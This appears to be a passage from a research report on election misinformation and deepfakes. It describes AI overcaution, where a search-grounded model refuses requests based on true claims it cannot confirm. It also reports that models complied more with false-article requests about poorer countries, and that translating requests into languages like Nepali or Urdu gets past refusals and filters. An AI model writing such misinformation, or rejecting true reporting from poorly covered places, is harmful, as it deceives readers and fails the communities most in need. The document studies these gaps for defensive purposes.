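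Experts who favour regulation may be thinking of governments they trust. Loth and colleagues surveyed 54 specialists between July 2025 and March 2026 and asked them to rate five remedies from 1 to 7. The scores were 5.24 for government regulation, 5.20 for watermarking, 5.07 for media literacy, 4.91 for enforcement by platforms and 4.57 for technical detection. The first four were too close to rank. When the experts had to choose, 30 per cent called regulation the most effective remedy and 15 per cent the least effective. For media literacy, the figures were 26 and 24 per cent.

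About 91 per cent of the experts worked in Europe or North America, and none in Africa or Latin America. The survey's options did not include support for independent newsrooms, so it cannot show how experts would rank journalism against regulation. A third of the respondents pointed out that public awareness tools mainly reach people who are already confident with technology.

### Safeguards inside AI models

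AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, tested whether this training protects all countries equally. They collected false claims that fact-checkers had exposed in eight regions, turned them into 440 requests for news articles, and translated each into eight languages. They replaced the names of people and places so that the same request could target any of 195 countries.

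Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the requested article more often when it was about a poorer country. In English, it complied 65.6 per cent of the time for the United States and 65.9 per cent for Britain, but 82.0 per cent for Yemen and 83.3 per cent for Eswatini. Across all countries, compliance tended to fall as the United Nations' Human Development Index rose (correlation −0.355). The index accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation between countries.

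Language often affected whether a model refused more than the country did. Native speakers who checked a smaller set of answers found that Llama almost always complied in Nepali, and that OpenAI's GPT-4o often complied with every request in Urdu. A forger can therefore get past some refusals by translating the request.

Extra filters had similar gaps. Llama Guard 3, Meta's program for screening requests, flagged 43 per cent of the English requests as unsafe but 9 per cent of those in Igbo, a Nigerian language. Khan and colleagues also made the model search the web for evidence before writing. This cut the misinformation it produced by up to 53 per cent, but it also refused many requests based on true claims because it could not find clear confirmation. Its judgements were generally best when it searched in the language of the country concerned.

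This kind of overcaution could directly help someone who falsely calls evidence fake. A model that rejects stories because it finds no online reports of them will tend to reject true stories from places with few newsrooms, where local fact-checkers are also scarcest. People who ask a chatbot whether a picture is real, as users asked Grok about Iran, may get the worst answers about the countries that most need checks.

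The practical effect on campaigns is probably smaller than the percentages suggest. Even for the best-protected countries, the models wrote false articles in nearly two cases out of three, and text was never the main expense of a campaign. Both models are well behind current ones, and Khan and colleagues did not test images, audio or video. Newer models may refuse more evenly across countries, but anyone can still download an old one.

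### Where money and reach are short

Namibia held its November 2024 election with strong democratic habits and limited technology. CIVICUS reports many crude manipulations, mostly on WhatsApp, but no verified deepfakes. One AI-made picture showed the presidential candidate Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah collapsing at a rally. She won with 58 per cent of the vote and became the country's first female president. Namibia Fact Check coordinated a coalition of media and civil society groups to counter such claims, with support from Africa Check and money from Google.

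CIVICUS attributes some of Namibia's resilience to high trust in the media, citing the 75 per cent of Namibians who believe that journalists can report without government interference. But people can believe that journalists are free and still doubt what they write. The 74 per cent who report high trust in the election authorities are better evidence, though those authorities struggled to answer the false claims, and newsrooms spread some of them through careless reporting. The fakes were also mostly poor, so the election did not test how Namibia would cope with convincing ones.

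Ecuador had fewer of these advantages. Violence and threats have driven some of its journalists into exile or anonymity. European Union observers of the 2025 election counted 63 manipulated videos, 55 images and six cloned voices or altered recordings. When pro-Kremlin operatives tried to cast doubt on the result, the electoral council rejected their claims, and observers from the Organisation of American States supported the council. An outside body with its own staff in the country can therefore verify claims where reporters are in danger, at least on questions such as vote counts.

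Sudan has neither a safe press nor a trusted authority. Mohamed thinks that technical safeguards and regulation have little chance there soon, and concentrates on helping audiences. The proposals include:

- lasting funds for fact-checkers;
- fact-checks on radio, on television and at community meetings, for people who are not online;
- a WhatsApp tipline, based on one in Brazil, to which people can forward suspicious messages;
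- teaching people how AI fakes work before they encounter one.

Nobody has tested these safeguards in Sudan. A tipline can return only existing fact-checks, and it stops working in an internet shutdown. State television reaches many people, but it has itself broadcast a fake recording. Lessons about fakes could deepen doubt in a country where many people already reject genuine videos. Mohamed warns that such lessons can raise scepticism without making people better at telling real from fake.

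Existing Sudanese law is also a poor foundation for safeguards. It punishes online falsehoods intended to "diminish the prestige of the state" with prison or flogging, so a wartime government could use it against people who authenticate footage of its abuses. Funding independent fact-checkers from abroad avoids that problem but gives their critics another reason to call them biased.

### Matching safeguards to surroundings

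The safeguards that work mostly strengthen existing verifiers, such as newsrooms and experts. Training, labels and detectors help somewhat when people have one to turn to, but may only add doubt when they do not. Where a government controls the main outlets, the priority is to keep some independent source operating. Hungarians did this under Orbán through tax donations to Telex and Partizán.

In the table, "tested" means an experiment measured the effect on people, and "inferred" means the entry is based on documented cases or on reasoning from experiments elsewhere. A country may fit two rows because different groups trust different outlets.

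| Environment | Likeliest to help | Basis | Likeliest to misfire | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free and trusted, such as Germany | A familiar newsroom that checks a recording and publishes its evidence | Partly tested: a warning sent loyal readers back to their newspaper, but the trial involved no disputed recording | General warnings that anything may be AI | Tested: trust in all outlets fell slightly |
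| Free but distrusted, such as the United States | Fact-checks of specific claims | Tested on false claims, with effects that vanished in a week; inferred for false denials | News reports that stress how common misinformation is | Tested: people doubted true claims more |
| Captured and trusted, such as Singapore | Independent reporting from small outlets or from abroad, with the original evidence | Inferred | Giving the government power to rule on what is false | Partly tested: pro-government debunks lowered belief in critical stories in Russia; inferred for correction orders |
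| Closed or at war, such as Iran or Sudan | Footage from several witnesses, checked abroad and sent back by radio or phone | Inferred | Public AI detectors used without expert help | Inferred from cases in Myanmar and Iran |
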